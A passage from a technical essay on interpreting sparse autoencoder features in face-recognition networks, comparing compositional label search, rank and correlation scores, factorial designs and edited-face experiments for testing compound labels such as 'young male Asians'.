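A better sample for "young male Asians" would include each person only once, as Todorov and colleagues do when they check the 10,000 strongest photographs for a concept. Their "forehead dot" feature in an AdaFace network shows that a pattern can persist when each person appears only once. The feature's 10,000 photographs each show a different person, and CLIP assigned 82.5 per cent of them to the concept. The strongest photographs for the "bindi" feature, by contrast, show only 41 people. It would be best to choose each person's photograph at random, because choosing the strongest one favours people with many photographs, who have more chances to score highly.

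The sample should also cover the whole range of activations. An analyst could divide the photographs that activate the feature into five equal groups, from strongest to weakest, and take 100 people from each. Annotators who didn't know the activations would record race, gender and age separately for every face. With 100 people in a group, a share of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The average over the five groups estimates the label's precision for everyone who activates the feature, whereas the 256 strongest photographs give its precision only for the top of the ranking.

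If the feature requires all three attributes, most faces should fit the full label even in the weakest group. If it adds them up and the threshold is low, the weaker groups should contain more and more young Asian women and older Asian men. With a high threshold, an additive feature would exclude those faces and look like a conjunction in every group. To tell the two apart, the analyst can add a sixth group of faces from just below the threshold, ranked by the encoder sum. If the feature is additive, this group should contain many faces with two of the three attributes, because they fall only a little short of the threshold.

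## Searching for compound labels and scoring them on a whole dataset

Someone who looks at the photographs that activate a feature and thinks of "young male Asians" has considered only one of many possible labels. If every photograph in a collection has attribute labels, a program can combine them in thousands of ways and compare each combination with the photographs that activate the feature. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this kind of search as an extension of Network Dissection, which gives each unit only one concept.

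### Labels built with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 image network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and airports. Each unit produces a grid of activations across the picture. The researchers enlarged this grid to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where the activation was in the unit's top 0.5 per cent over the whole dataset. The dataset also had masks for 1,105 concepts, which mark the pixels that show, for example, water or a bed.

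The program combines these masks. "A AND B" marks the pixels that lie in both masks, "A OR B" those in at least one, and "NOT A" those outside A. It scores each combination L by its intersection over union with the set of active pixels A,

IoU = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|,

which is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they don't overlap.

The connectors AND, OR and AND NOT can combine 1,105 concepts into about 12 billion labels of up to three concepts, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores each concept alone and keeps the best ten. It extends each of these with every other concept and connector, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the labels reach a chosen length.

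The average IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and hardly rose after that. Network Dissection's label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept label raised this to 0.12 and a ten-concept label to 0.17, and the longer labels showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Longer labels were also more likely to belong to a single unit, as 97 per cent of three-concept labels did, compared with 42 per cent of one-concept labels.

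Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. Most of the combinations are lists of alternatives joined by OR. Only ten of the 128 units had a label that narrows a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network classified the scene as a grotto, which supported that label. The label "young male Asians" needs AND twice, and the search on scenes produced few examples of that kind.

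### Scoring "Asian" against "young male Asians"

A template unit or sparse feature has one value per photograph, so the same search can run on photographs instead of pixels. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 photographs. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Label | Photographs it covers | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 20,000 | 980 | 98% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
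| Young male Asians | 3,000 | 900 | 90% | 30% | 29% |

The label "Asian" describes 19,020 photographs that don't activate the feature. Even if all 1,000 active photographs showed Asian faces, the label's IoU could not exceed 1,000 / 20,000, or 5 per cent. If we looked only at the active photographs, we would miss this problem and prefer "Asian", because it describes more of them.

The compound label doesn't score higher simply because it is narrower. If the feature's activation didn't depend on age or gender, young men would make up 15 per cent of the active Asian faces, the same as their share of all the Asian faces. The compound label would then overlap with the feature on only 147 photographs, and its IoU would be 3.8 per cent, lower than that of "Asian".

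A label can win without all its words being necessary, however. Adding a word with AND removes some photographs from the label. A little algebra shows that this raises the IoU whenever the share of the removed photographs that activate the feature is below

|A ∩ L| / (|A| + |L|),

where L is the label before the change. Suppose "young Asian" covers 6,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, and the feature is active on 690 of the men and 250 of the women. The threshold is 940 / 7,000, or 13.4 per cent, and only 8.3 per cent of the women activate the feature. Adding "male" therefore raises the IoU, from 15.5 to 20.8 per cent, although women account for more than a quarter of the young Asian faces that activate the feature. An AND in the best label means that the excluded faces activate the feature less often, which is a much weaker claim than a conjunction.

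OR raises the IoU if the share of added photographs that activate the feature is above the same threshold. When the IoU is about 0.06, as it was for Mu and Andreas's one-concept labels, the threshold is below 6 per cent, so a concept can be added to a unit's label even if it rarely activates the unit.

### Held-out photographs and a penalty for length

A search over labels of up to ten concepts includes all the shorter labels, so the best score cannot fall as the limit increases. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

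Chance contributes to this. CelebA's 40 attributes allow 538,240 labels of up to three attributes. In a labelled collection of 200,000 photographs, a feature that is active on one photograph in a thousand would be active on about 200. If a few people in those 200 photographs happened to wear hats, one of the half-million labels would probably match that coincidence and score slightly better.

The remedy is to choose the label on one set of photographs and score it on another, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend for all kinds of labels in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. For faces, all the photographs of one person should go into the same set. Otherwise, a label that fits the quirks of a few people in the first set would also fit photographs of those people in the second.

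Testing on held-out photographs doesn't remove words that make a real but tiny difference, so the search also needs a penalty for each word. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, stop adding concepts once the next one improves the fit too little. In the table above, the two words added to "Asian" raise the IoU by 24 points. In Mu and Andreas's experiment, going from one concept to ten raised the average IoU by four points, or less than half a point per added concept. A rule that required each word to add at least one point would keep "young" and "male", if each met that threshold on its own, but would shorten many of the ten-concept labels for scenes.

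### Labels that beam search misses

Beam search can lose a combination whose parts score badly on their own, because it drops those parts at an early step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens. For each partial label, their program calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach, and it discards the partial label only if that limit is below a score already guaranteed elsewhere in the search. It therefore always finds the best label up to the chosen length. On a collection with 1,198 overlapping concepts, this took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than ordinary beam search.

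Beam search missed the best label for 9 per cent of the units in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161. Most of the missed labels used different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT. So beam search may be biased against compound labels, and their shortage in earlier results is weaker evidence against conjunctions than it seemed.

But the scores improved very little. Among the ResNet-18 units for which the two searches returned different labels, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077, and it rose even less in the other networks. Labels with different meanings can therefore fit a unit almost equally well, and a few pixels may determine which one ranks first.

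Two different labels can have the same IoU. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate it. This can't be tested on the dataset, which contains no ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without the untested claim. A label for faces such as "(bearded OR Asian) AND NOT infant" would have the same problem, because no photograph shows a bearded infant.

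The optimal search is slower when few places in the data carry exactly one concept. It would probably be slow on faces, since every face has an age, a gender and a race. But with only 40 attributes, a program could score all 538,240 labels without either method.

### Different labels for strong and weak activations

Mu and Andreas labelled only the top 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations on scenes. La Rosa and colleagues divided all of each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept label for each range. The table gives averages for the last layer of ResNet-18, with precision and recall measured over pixels. A default label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", is one that the search also finds for networks with random weights.

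| Range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The labels with the highest IoU are the least informative, because two large sets overlap a lot by chance. If each covers half the pixels at random, their IoU is 0.33, so a raw IoU means little without a chance baseline. In the invented face example, chance would give an IoU of about 1 per cent for "Asian" and 0.8 per cent for "young male Asians". Both labels do better than that, the compound label by a wide margin.

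Many units had related labels that grew more specific as activation increased. The label for unit 455, for example, was about streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings. Other units changed subject. Unit 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. Counting all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85 per cent of units responded to unrelated concepts, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found in the highest range. They caution that these judgements are subjective.

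A sparse feature is zero for most faces, so the activation ranges would divide only the small share of photographs that activate it. If "young male Asians" described the strongest range and "Asian" the weakest, the full label would fit only some of the feature's activations.

### Weighted sums instead of logic

Oikarinen and Weng object to logical labels because the search has to turn each activation into a yes or a no. For the additive mixture from the opening section, in which an Asian face adds 0.5, a male face 0.3 and a young face 0.2, the best logical label depends entirely on where the analyst puts the threshold.

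| Active if the sum exceeds | Logical label that fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | Asian AND male AND young |
| 0.75 | Asian AND male |
| 0.60 | Asian AND (male OR young) |
| 0.45 | Asian OR (male AND young) |
| 0.25 | Asian OR male |
| 0.10 | Asian OR male OR young |

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts,

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x),

where P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that image x shows concept cᵢ. The probabilities come from dataset labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The program fits the weights on 70 per cent of the images, uses at most ten concepts, and keeps 20 per cent of the images for the final score. This is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, with a different SigLIP model making the predictions, so that one model's misunderstanding of a concept doesn't count in its own favour.

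They also showed why the whole range of activations matters. When they switched off the units of ResNet-50 one at a time, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of its effect on the network's output. One unit responded most strongly to images of snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, and the weighted sum included both.

The correlations averaged around 0.4, about twice as high as for earlier methods, but a correlation of 0.4 explains only about 16 per cent of the variation. Oikarinen and Weng also tested replacing a unit's real activations in the last block of ResNet-50 with the predicted ones. This scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the score from using the unit's average activation and 1 is perfect.

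A good fit wouldn't prove that a feature adds up attributes, because a weighted sum can also fit a pure conjunction fairly well. Suppose half the faces in a collection are Asian, half are male and half are young, and the three attributes are unrelated. If a feature's activation is 1 for young Asian men and 0 for everyone else, the best weighted sum predicts 0.5 for a young Asian man and 0.25 for a face with two of the three attributes. These predictions still have a correlation of √(3/7), or 0.65, with the real activations, well above the average that Oikarinen and Weng achieved on real units. The concepts that the program can choose from should therefore include "young male Asian" as well as the three separate words. For a sparse feature, predicting the encoder sum instead of the activation would also help.

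### Scoring by rank

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, keep logical labels but avoid the threshold. Their method, INVERT, scores a label by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random image that fits the label activates the unit more strongly than one that doesn't. INVERT needs labels only for whole images, which suits face templates, and it tests whether the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. But the test is easy to pass with a large collection of images, and it doesn't correct for the thousands of labels that the search has already rejected.

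Ranking labels by score tends to favour narrow ones. For one ResNet-18 unit, Bykov and colleagues found "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which scored 0.96 but covers only 0.3 per cent of the images. When they required labels to cover at least 1 per cent, the best one was a broader description of public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which scored 0.82. Which of the two labels is chosen therefore depends on the minimum coverage the analyst sets.

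Sparse features are also hard to score because nearly all faces tie at zero. If ties count as half, a label's score can hardly exceed ½ + recall/2. With a recall of 3 per cent, the upper end of the earlier estimate for "young male Asians", the label would score only about 0.52 even if the feature never activated for anyone else. Ranking the faces by encoder sum would break the ties.

A search can find only labels that are in its vocabulary. Bykov and colleagues found that the best single label for one unit was "African chameleon". They then added pictures with Chinese and Latin watermarks to the dataset, and the best label became "Chinese text", with a score of 0.99. Similarly, a unit that responds to a particular hairstyle could get the label "young male Asians" if the dataset had no label for the hairstyle.

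### Checking the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two simple tests of the scores. They take the correct label for a unit and either remove it from a random half of the images it describes or add it to an equal number of images that it doesn't describe. The first change imitates a label that is too narrow, and the second imitates one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table shows the results for a feature that is active on exactly the 1,000 of 100,000 photographs that its label describes.

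| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Half the correct images removed | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.997 |
| 1,000 wrong images added | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.750 |

Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 scores, using simulated units and real ones from vision and language networks. A score passed if it fell for more than 90 per cent of units in every version. Only five passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

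Precision alone never falls when the label becomes broader. Oikarinen and colleagues call this score "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. A survey that shows people only the strongest photographs has the same defect. The ranking score that INVERT uses failed the other test, which removes correct labels, because the score hardly changes when the concept is rare. SCOUT's selectivity score has nearly the same form as another score that failed this test.

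Even a good scoring method can fail on a badly chosen sample. Correlation passed on the full data but failed when half the images came from the top of the ranking and half were random. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that tests each description on held-out images that activate the feature and on random images, then computes F1. In the invented example, F1 over all 100,000 photographs is 9 per cent for "Asian" and 45 per cent for the compound label. On a sample of 50 active and 50 inactive photographs, the expected scores would be about 90 and 94 per cent. The gap shrinks because the sample contains far too few of the inactive Asian faces that count against the broader label.

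A score should also pick out the right label when that label is known. This can be tested on a classifier's output units, since each is supposed to detect a particular class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of unit and label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision alone 0.67. In a similar test on three object classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of output units, compared with about 19 per cent for Network Dissection, which had to use rough masks made from bounding boxes.

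These units mostly have simple labels, so they don't show whether a method can recover a compound one. An analyst can test this by building artificial features with known rules. One might be active only for young Asian men, another for all Asian faces, and a third for faces whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The search should return the rule behind each feature. However, it couldn't distinguish a conjunction from a weighted sum with a threshold of 0.85, because the two are active on exactly the same faces, as the table of thresholds shows.

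Researchers could also use artificial features to test methods that run their own experiments. MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) is an AI agent that repeatedly designs and runs experiments on a concept before describing it. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), it is too expensive for a dictionary of thousands of sparse features, but not for a handful. An analyst could use a less expensive search to find features with promising compound labels, then run MAIA only on those.

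### Using these methods on faces

The experiments with logical search, INVERT and weighted sums described here used networks for scenes, objects and text. The closest method for faces is Teotia and colleagues' Hierarchical Network Dissection, but it doesn't combine labels with AND, OR or NOT. Rot and colleagues classified the photographs with the strongest and weakest activations, but these are too small a part of the collection to calculate an IoU.

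A search for "young male Asians" in a collection of millions would need race, gender and age for every photograph, and these would have to come from classifiers. Suppose the classifiers are right 95, 90 and 80 per cent of the time for race, gender and age, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right about a photograph is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684.

So at least one part of the description is wrong for nearly a third of the photographs. The share with all three parts correct could be as high as 80 per cent if the errors tend to fall on the same blurred photographs, and it is 65 per cent if they never coincide.

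The effect on a rare combination is worse. Suppose that, of 100,000 faces, 20 per cent are Asian, half are male and 30 per cent are young, and that the three attributes are independent. Then 3,000 faces show young Asian men. If each classifier is equally accurate for faces with and without its attribute, the three together will assign the full label to about 4,370 photographs, but only 2,052 of these, fewer than half, will show young Asian men.

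A feature that encodes a conjunction perfectly would therefore get a poor score. If a feature were active on exactly the 3,000 young Asian men, the measured IoU of its correct label would be 39 per cent instead of 100. The label "Asian" would score 12 per cent instead of 15, so the correct label would still score higher, but by a much smaller margin. A low IoU for a compound label may be due as much to classifier errors as to the feature.

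Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they can change which label scores highest. If the gender classifier often mistook young Asian women for men, a feature that responded equally to both sexes would seem to favour men. This could happen even if the classifier were 90 per cent accurate overall. Analysts would need to check the classifier by hand on young Asian women in particular, both those who activate the feature and those who don't.

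## Testing each part of a label with controlled comparisons and edited faces

Even with perfect attribute labels, a search over a dataset is limited by the faces it happens to contain. If nearly all the Asian men in a collection are young, there are too few older ones to show whether "young" belongs in the label "young male Asians". An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing or making faces in which age, gender and race vary separately. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue for controlled experiments because a concept can correlate with a model's activations without causing its decisions.

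In their own work, they found a sparse feature in CLIP that responds to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana. "South America" would describe those pictures as well as "Brazil" does, but the feature did not respond to near misses such as Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, which counts against the broader label.

### Eight groups of faces

Three yes-or-no attributes divide faces into eight groups, from young Asian men to older women who are not Asian. Testing every combination makes this a factorial design. Each group needs the same number of people and the same number of photographs per person, preferably one, so that no single face dominates an average. The groups should also match in head angle, lighting and picture quality. If the photographs of young Asian men were sharper than the rest, a feature that responds to sharp pictures would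 look like one that responds to young Asian men.

Real photographs are hard to match this closely, so some researchers generate faces instead. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used synthetic faces that differ in race and gender, and varied the pose, lighting, expression and age of each one. Human annotators mostly saw the intended age, skin colour and gender, and rated more than 70 per cent of the images in every group as likely or certainly real. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) describes the same set, in which six starting faces, one for each combination of two genders and three races, share the same facial proportions, clothing and background as far as possible. Each has nine further versions that differ in age, nine in smile, seven in lighting and four in pose. The six groups still differed slightly in brightness.

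The attributes of generated faces need checking too. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) used eight image generators to make 100 faces for each combination of gender, race and age, and ran the classifier FairFace on them. FairFace was almost always right about gender and reliably separated Asian from white faces. On real photographs, it was right 97 per cent of the time for gender, 90 per cent for race and 73 per cent for age. Its age errors were off by one age band, so an analyst can avoid most of them by comparing groups further apart, such as people in their twenties and people in their fifties.

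The analyst also has to choose which faces count as "not Asian". If all the comparison faces are white, a feature that responds to every group except white people will look like a feature for Asian faces. Repeating the test with Black, Indian and other comparison groups would show the mistake.

### Main effects and interactions

Let m be the average response in a group. The main effect of an attribute is the average over the four groups that have it minus the average over the four that don't. For two attributes, such as youth and maleness, the interaction is

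(m₁₁ − m₁₀) − (m₀₁ − m₀₀),

where the first subscript is 1 for young faces and the second is 1 for men. The first bracket is the difference that gender makes among young people, and the second is the difference it makes among older ones. If the two differences are equal, the interaction is zero. Of the three invented units that all predicted gender perfectly in an earlier table, the one for which age mattered only among men has an interaction of (1.0 − 0.2) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4. The other two have none.

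With three attributes, the analyst calculates this quantity once for the Asian faces and once for the others. The average of the two results is the overall two-way interaction of youth and maleness, and the first result minus the second is the three-way interaction. The table uses the activations from the opening section to show what each of the three readings of "young male Asians" predicts.

| Effect | One attribute (Asian) | Conjunction | Additive mixture |
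|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of Asian | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Main effect of male | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Main effect of young | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Each two-way interaction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three-way interaction | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that responds only to a conjunction of age, gender and race still shows a main effect of each, because its response to that one group raises the average for every attribute the group has. Finding that all three attributes matter is therefore not evidence for or against a conjunction.

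Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If responses vary equally within every group, the standard error of the three-way interaction is four times that of a main effect. A pure conjunction is still easy to find, because its three-way interaction is also four times as large as its main effects, but a weaker interaction could need far more faces. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) recommends planning with the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a claimed effect is real. This depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand, the significance level, and the test's power, or chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose one feature in ten has a real interaction and the significance level is 5 per cent. Then 64 per cent of positive results are correct if the test has 80 per cent power, but only 40 per cent are if it has 30 per cent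 power.

With enough data, almost every effect is significant. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated network with fixed random connections. Nobody had trained its units to detect combinations, yet 99.9 per cent of them had a significant interaction between two task variables. The size of an interaction relative to the main effects is more informative than its significance.

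### Two kinds of mixture

Neuroscientists say that a cell that responds to several variables has mixed selectivity. The selectivity is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables' separate effects, and nonlinear if the variables also interact. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the extreme example of a cell that responds to a blonde actress but not to women, actresses or blonde hair separately.

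Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is in the brain. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that cells almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas named in its title. Johnston and colleagues use "conjunctive coding" to mean nonlinear mixed selectivity. For sparse features, the two terms are better kept separate, because a sum followed by a threshold can also produce a nonlinear response.

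### How a threshold turns a sum into a conjunction

Suppose a feature first computes

z = young + male + Asian,

where each term is 1 if the face has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and then outputs ReLU(z − 2.5). A young Asian man has z = 3 and an output of 0.5, while every near miss has z = 2 and an output of 0. As in the opening section's example, the output is a perfect conjunction although z has no interaction.

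The next table adds two lower thresholds for comparison. The last two rows give the interactions that an analyst would calculate from each column.

| Attributes present | z | ReLU(z − 2.5) | ReLU(z − 1.5) | ReLU(z − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each two-way interaction | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
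| Three-way interaction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Changing only the threshold can make the three-way interaction positive, zero or negative, so an analyst who looked only at the outputs could draw three different conclusions about the same sum.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that researchers can't interpret an interaction in a measured quantity, such as the probability of recalling a word, without knowing how that quantity depends on the mental process behind it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed save different amounts of time, so two factors whose effects add on one scale interact on the other.

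Some interactions remain under any change of scale. For example, a feature might respond more to young faces than to old ones among men, but do the opposite among women. No threshold on an additive sum can produce this crossover, because youth shifts the sum in the same direction for both genders. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of how genes and environments combine, makes the same point about a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. The label "young male Asians" doesn't imply a crossover, so an additive sum could still explain it.

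### Reading the value before the threshold

A psychologist can't look up the amount of information in someone's memory. An analyst with a sparse autoencoder can calculate the value before the threshold for any face. For one feature with encoder weights w and offset b, it is the encoder sum

z = w · x + b,

and the eight-group test should use this number alongside the activation.

The autoencoder's design affects how misleading the activations are. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that a ReLU feature measures how far a face lies beyond the threshold, so a face just beyond it gets a value close to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a JumpReLU feature, which outputs the whole sum if the sum exceeds the threshold θ and zero otherwise. With z as above and θ = 2.5, a young Asian man would score 3 and a young Asian woman 0, though their sums differ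 by only 1. The "young male Asians" feature comes from a JumpReLU autoencoder, so a large gap in activation between a face that fits the label and a near miss could hide a small gap in the sum.

The "bald white men" feature comes from a TopK autoencoder, so its cut-off depends on all the other features. It could have zero activation for a bald Black man even with an unchanged encoder sum, because other features became stronger. For TopK features, even a crossover in the activations would therefore not prove an interaction in the sum.

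Every face has an encoder sum, so the groups can also be compared when few faces activate the feature. The earlier estimate put the recall of "young male Asians" at no more than about 2 or 3 per cent. Among 100 randomly chosen young Asian men, two or three at most would activate the feature, and perhaps nobody in the other groups would, so average activations would depend on a handful of people.

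Because z is a weighted sum of the template's numbers, any interaction in z must already exist in the template. Let x̄ be the average template of a group, with subscripts for young, male and Asian in that order. The template's three-way interaction is the vector

I = x̄₁₁₁ − x̄₁₁₀ − x̄₁₀₁ − x̄₀₁₁ + x̄₁₀₀ + x̄₀₁₀ + x̄₀₀₁ − x̄₀₀₀,

and the interaction in a feature's encoder sum is w · I. The offset b cancels out. The analyst needs to compute I only once for the network and can then apply it to all 65,536 features. If I is zero, none of the features has a three-way interaction before its threshold, whatever its strongest photographs look like.

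An estimate of I will never be exactly zero. If templates have length 1 and those of different people have an average similarity of 0.08, as Rubab and colleagues found, then chance alone would give I a length of about 0.27 with 100 people in each group. Shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating I each time would show how large it gets by chance.

A feature whose template has no interactions can still fit many compound labels. There are 256 ways to choose which of the eight groups activate a feature, and a threshold on an additive sum can produce 104 of them. These include every conjunction, such as "young male Asians", but not "young men or older women", which would require the template itself to combine age and gender. So a sparse feature can match its compound label exactly while the network represents age, gender and race separately.

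### Trading one attribute for another

Attributes that come in degrees allow a further test. In the additive example, a face can make up for one missing attribute with more of the others. Suppose a man looks younger and more masculine than the typical young man in the test, so that both terms are 1.3, but doesn't look Asian at all, so that the third term is 0. His sum is 2.6, just above the threshold, and the feature gives 0.1. If z were the product of the three terms, his result would be 0 however young or masculine he looked.

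This test works only if the missing attribute is fully absent. Under a product rule, doubling one attribute makes up for halving another, so with half-Asian faces, one attribute would compensate for another to some extent under both rules.

Pharmacologists face a similar problem when they test whether two drugs do more together than separately. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* describes a way to test, on a grid of doses, whether the results fit a sum of separate effects, one for each drug. Each effect must only rise or only fall as the dose increases, but doubling the dose need not double it. The same approach would suit age, since a feature may respond equally to people of 20 and 30 and then respond much less as age increases further. The test has little power on a grid as small as three by three, so an analyst would want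 more age steps than "young", "middle-aged" and "old". Very exaggerated faces would be a separate concern, because the network never learned from anything like them.

### What happened when the beards came off

Rot and colleagues edited photographs to remove the attribute that a feature seemed to encode. They erased beards, baseball caps, eyeglasses and bindis, and added hair to bald men. They used 62 pairs of original and edited photographs for the bindi and 16 pairs for each of the other features. The table gives average activations, with standard deviations after the ± sign, and the average similarity between the original and edited templates.

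| Feature | Edit | Before | After | Template similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | Beard removed | 1.67 ± 0.41 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | Hair added | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | Cap removed | 1.52 ± 0.41 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | Glasses removed | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.002 ± 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | Bindi removed | 1.73 ± 0.34 | 0.39 ± 0.41 | 0.58 |

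Edited faces are better evidence than photographs of different people, because each face serves as its own comparison. The beard feature became inactive in all 16 cases when the beard was removed. If the 16 pictures show 16 different men, we can be 95 per cent confident that the feature would stay active for fewer than 17 per cent of similar men without their beards. Rot and colleagues don't say how many men the pictures show. Some of them may show the same man, because one man appears in 77 of the 256 photographs that activate this feature most strongly.

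The bindi feature did worse, although its label is the simplest of the five. It kept almost a quarter of its average activation after the edit. Either some of the edits left traces of the bindi, or the feature also responds to something else about the women who wear bindis.

Rot and colleagues conclude that selective editing can deactivate the features they interpreted. They note that the edited faces remained good biometric samples, since the templates kept about the same length. They add that the network would still recognise the same person, since every average similarity was far above the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.2.

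The counts of active features don't establish Rot and colleagues' further conclusion that the edits switched off only the interpreted feature and left the rest active. The count fell by about one or two in four of the five tests and stayed the same for "bald white men", but it would also fall by only one if 50 features switched off and 49 others switched on. For a TopK autoencoder, the count stays the same by design. The count for "bald white men" was about 199. Rot and colleagues list k = 200 for SwinFace and k = 400 for AdaFace, but the template lengths fit AdaFace, so this test may have used a different autoencoder from the one in their main comparison.

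The template similarities suggest that much more changed. A similarity of 0.73 means that removing the beard rotated the template by about 43 degrees. The activations of AdaFace's JumpReLU autoencoder add up to about 1,834 for an average face, and the beard feature supplied 1.67 of that. Many other features must have changed too, because the autoencoder rebuilds templates almost perfectly and a change in one ordinary feature could hardly rotate the template so far.

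### Edits without a control

A drop to zero also may not be specific to the attribute that was edited. The feature was active in the original pictures, so its activation had plenty of room to fall below the threshold. Almost any large change to the face might have had the same effect.

Suppose a JumpReLU feature has w · x = 3, an offset of −1.33 and a threshold of 1, so its activation is 1.67. An edit unrelated to beards turns the template by 43 degrees in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to w, so the edit mainly shrinks w · x, to about 0.73 × 3 = 2.19. The encoder sum is then 0.86, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0. These numbers are invented, and Rot and colleagues don't report the real threshold or encoder sums.

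Control edits would settle this. The analyst changes something the label doesn't mention, such as the background, a collar or a pair of earrings, and makes the change large enough to move the template as far as the beard edit did. If the feature stays active after these edits but stops activating when the beard is removed, it depends on the beard. Some controls need little extra work. For example, Rot and colleagues already know how to remove glasses, and removing them from bearded men would test the beard feature.

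### The words that nobody edited

Rot and colleagues edited faces for two of the three compound labels, changing only the beard for "older men, beards" and only baldness for "bald white men". They did not edit faces for "young male Asians". The edits support "beards" and "bald", but none tested the words for age, gender or race in any of the three labels.

Each of these tests covers two of the eight groups in the factorial design. That is enough to measure the effect of a beard on older men, but measuring an interaction requires at least four groups, so the published edits can't distinguish a conjunction from an additive mixture.

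The untested words in a label may name attributes that don't affect how strongly the feature responds. "Men" in "bald white men" is the obvious candidate. Nearly all bald adults are men, so nearly all the photographs that most strongly activate a feature for bald heads would show men. An examiner could correctly see men in those photographs but be wrong to include "men" in a label for what the feature encodes. "Men" in "older men, beards" has the same problem.

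To test one word in a label, the analyst has to hold the other words fixed and change only that one. For "men", this means comparing bald white men with bald white women, such as women who shave their heads or have lost their hair through illness. Comparing men with women in general would not be enough, because few women are bald and the feature would respond more to men even if it did not depend on gender.

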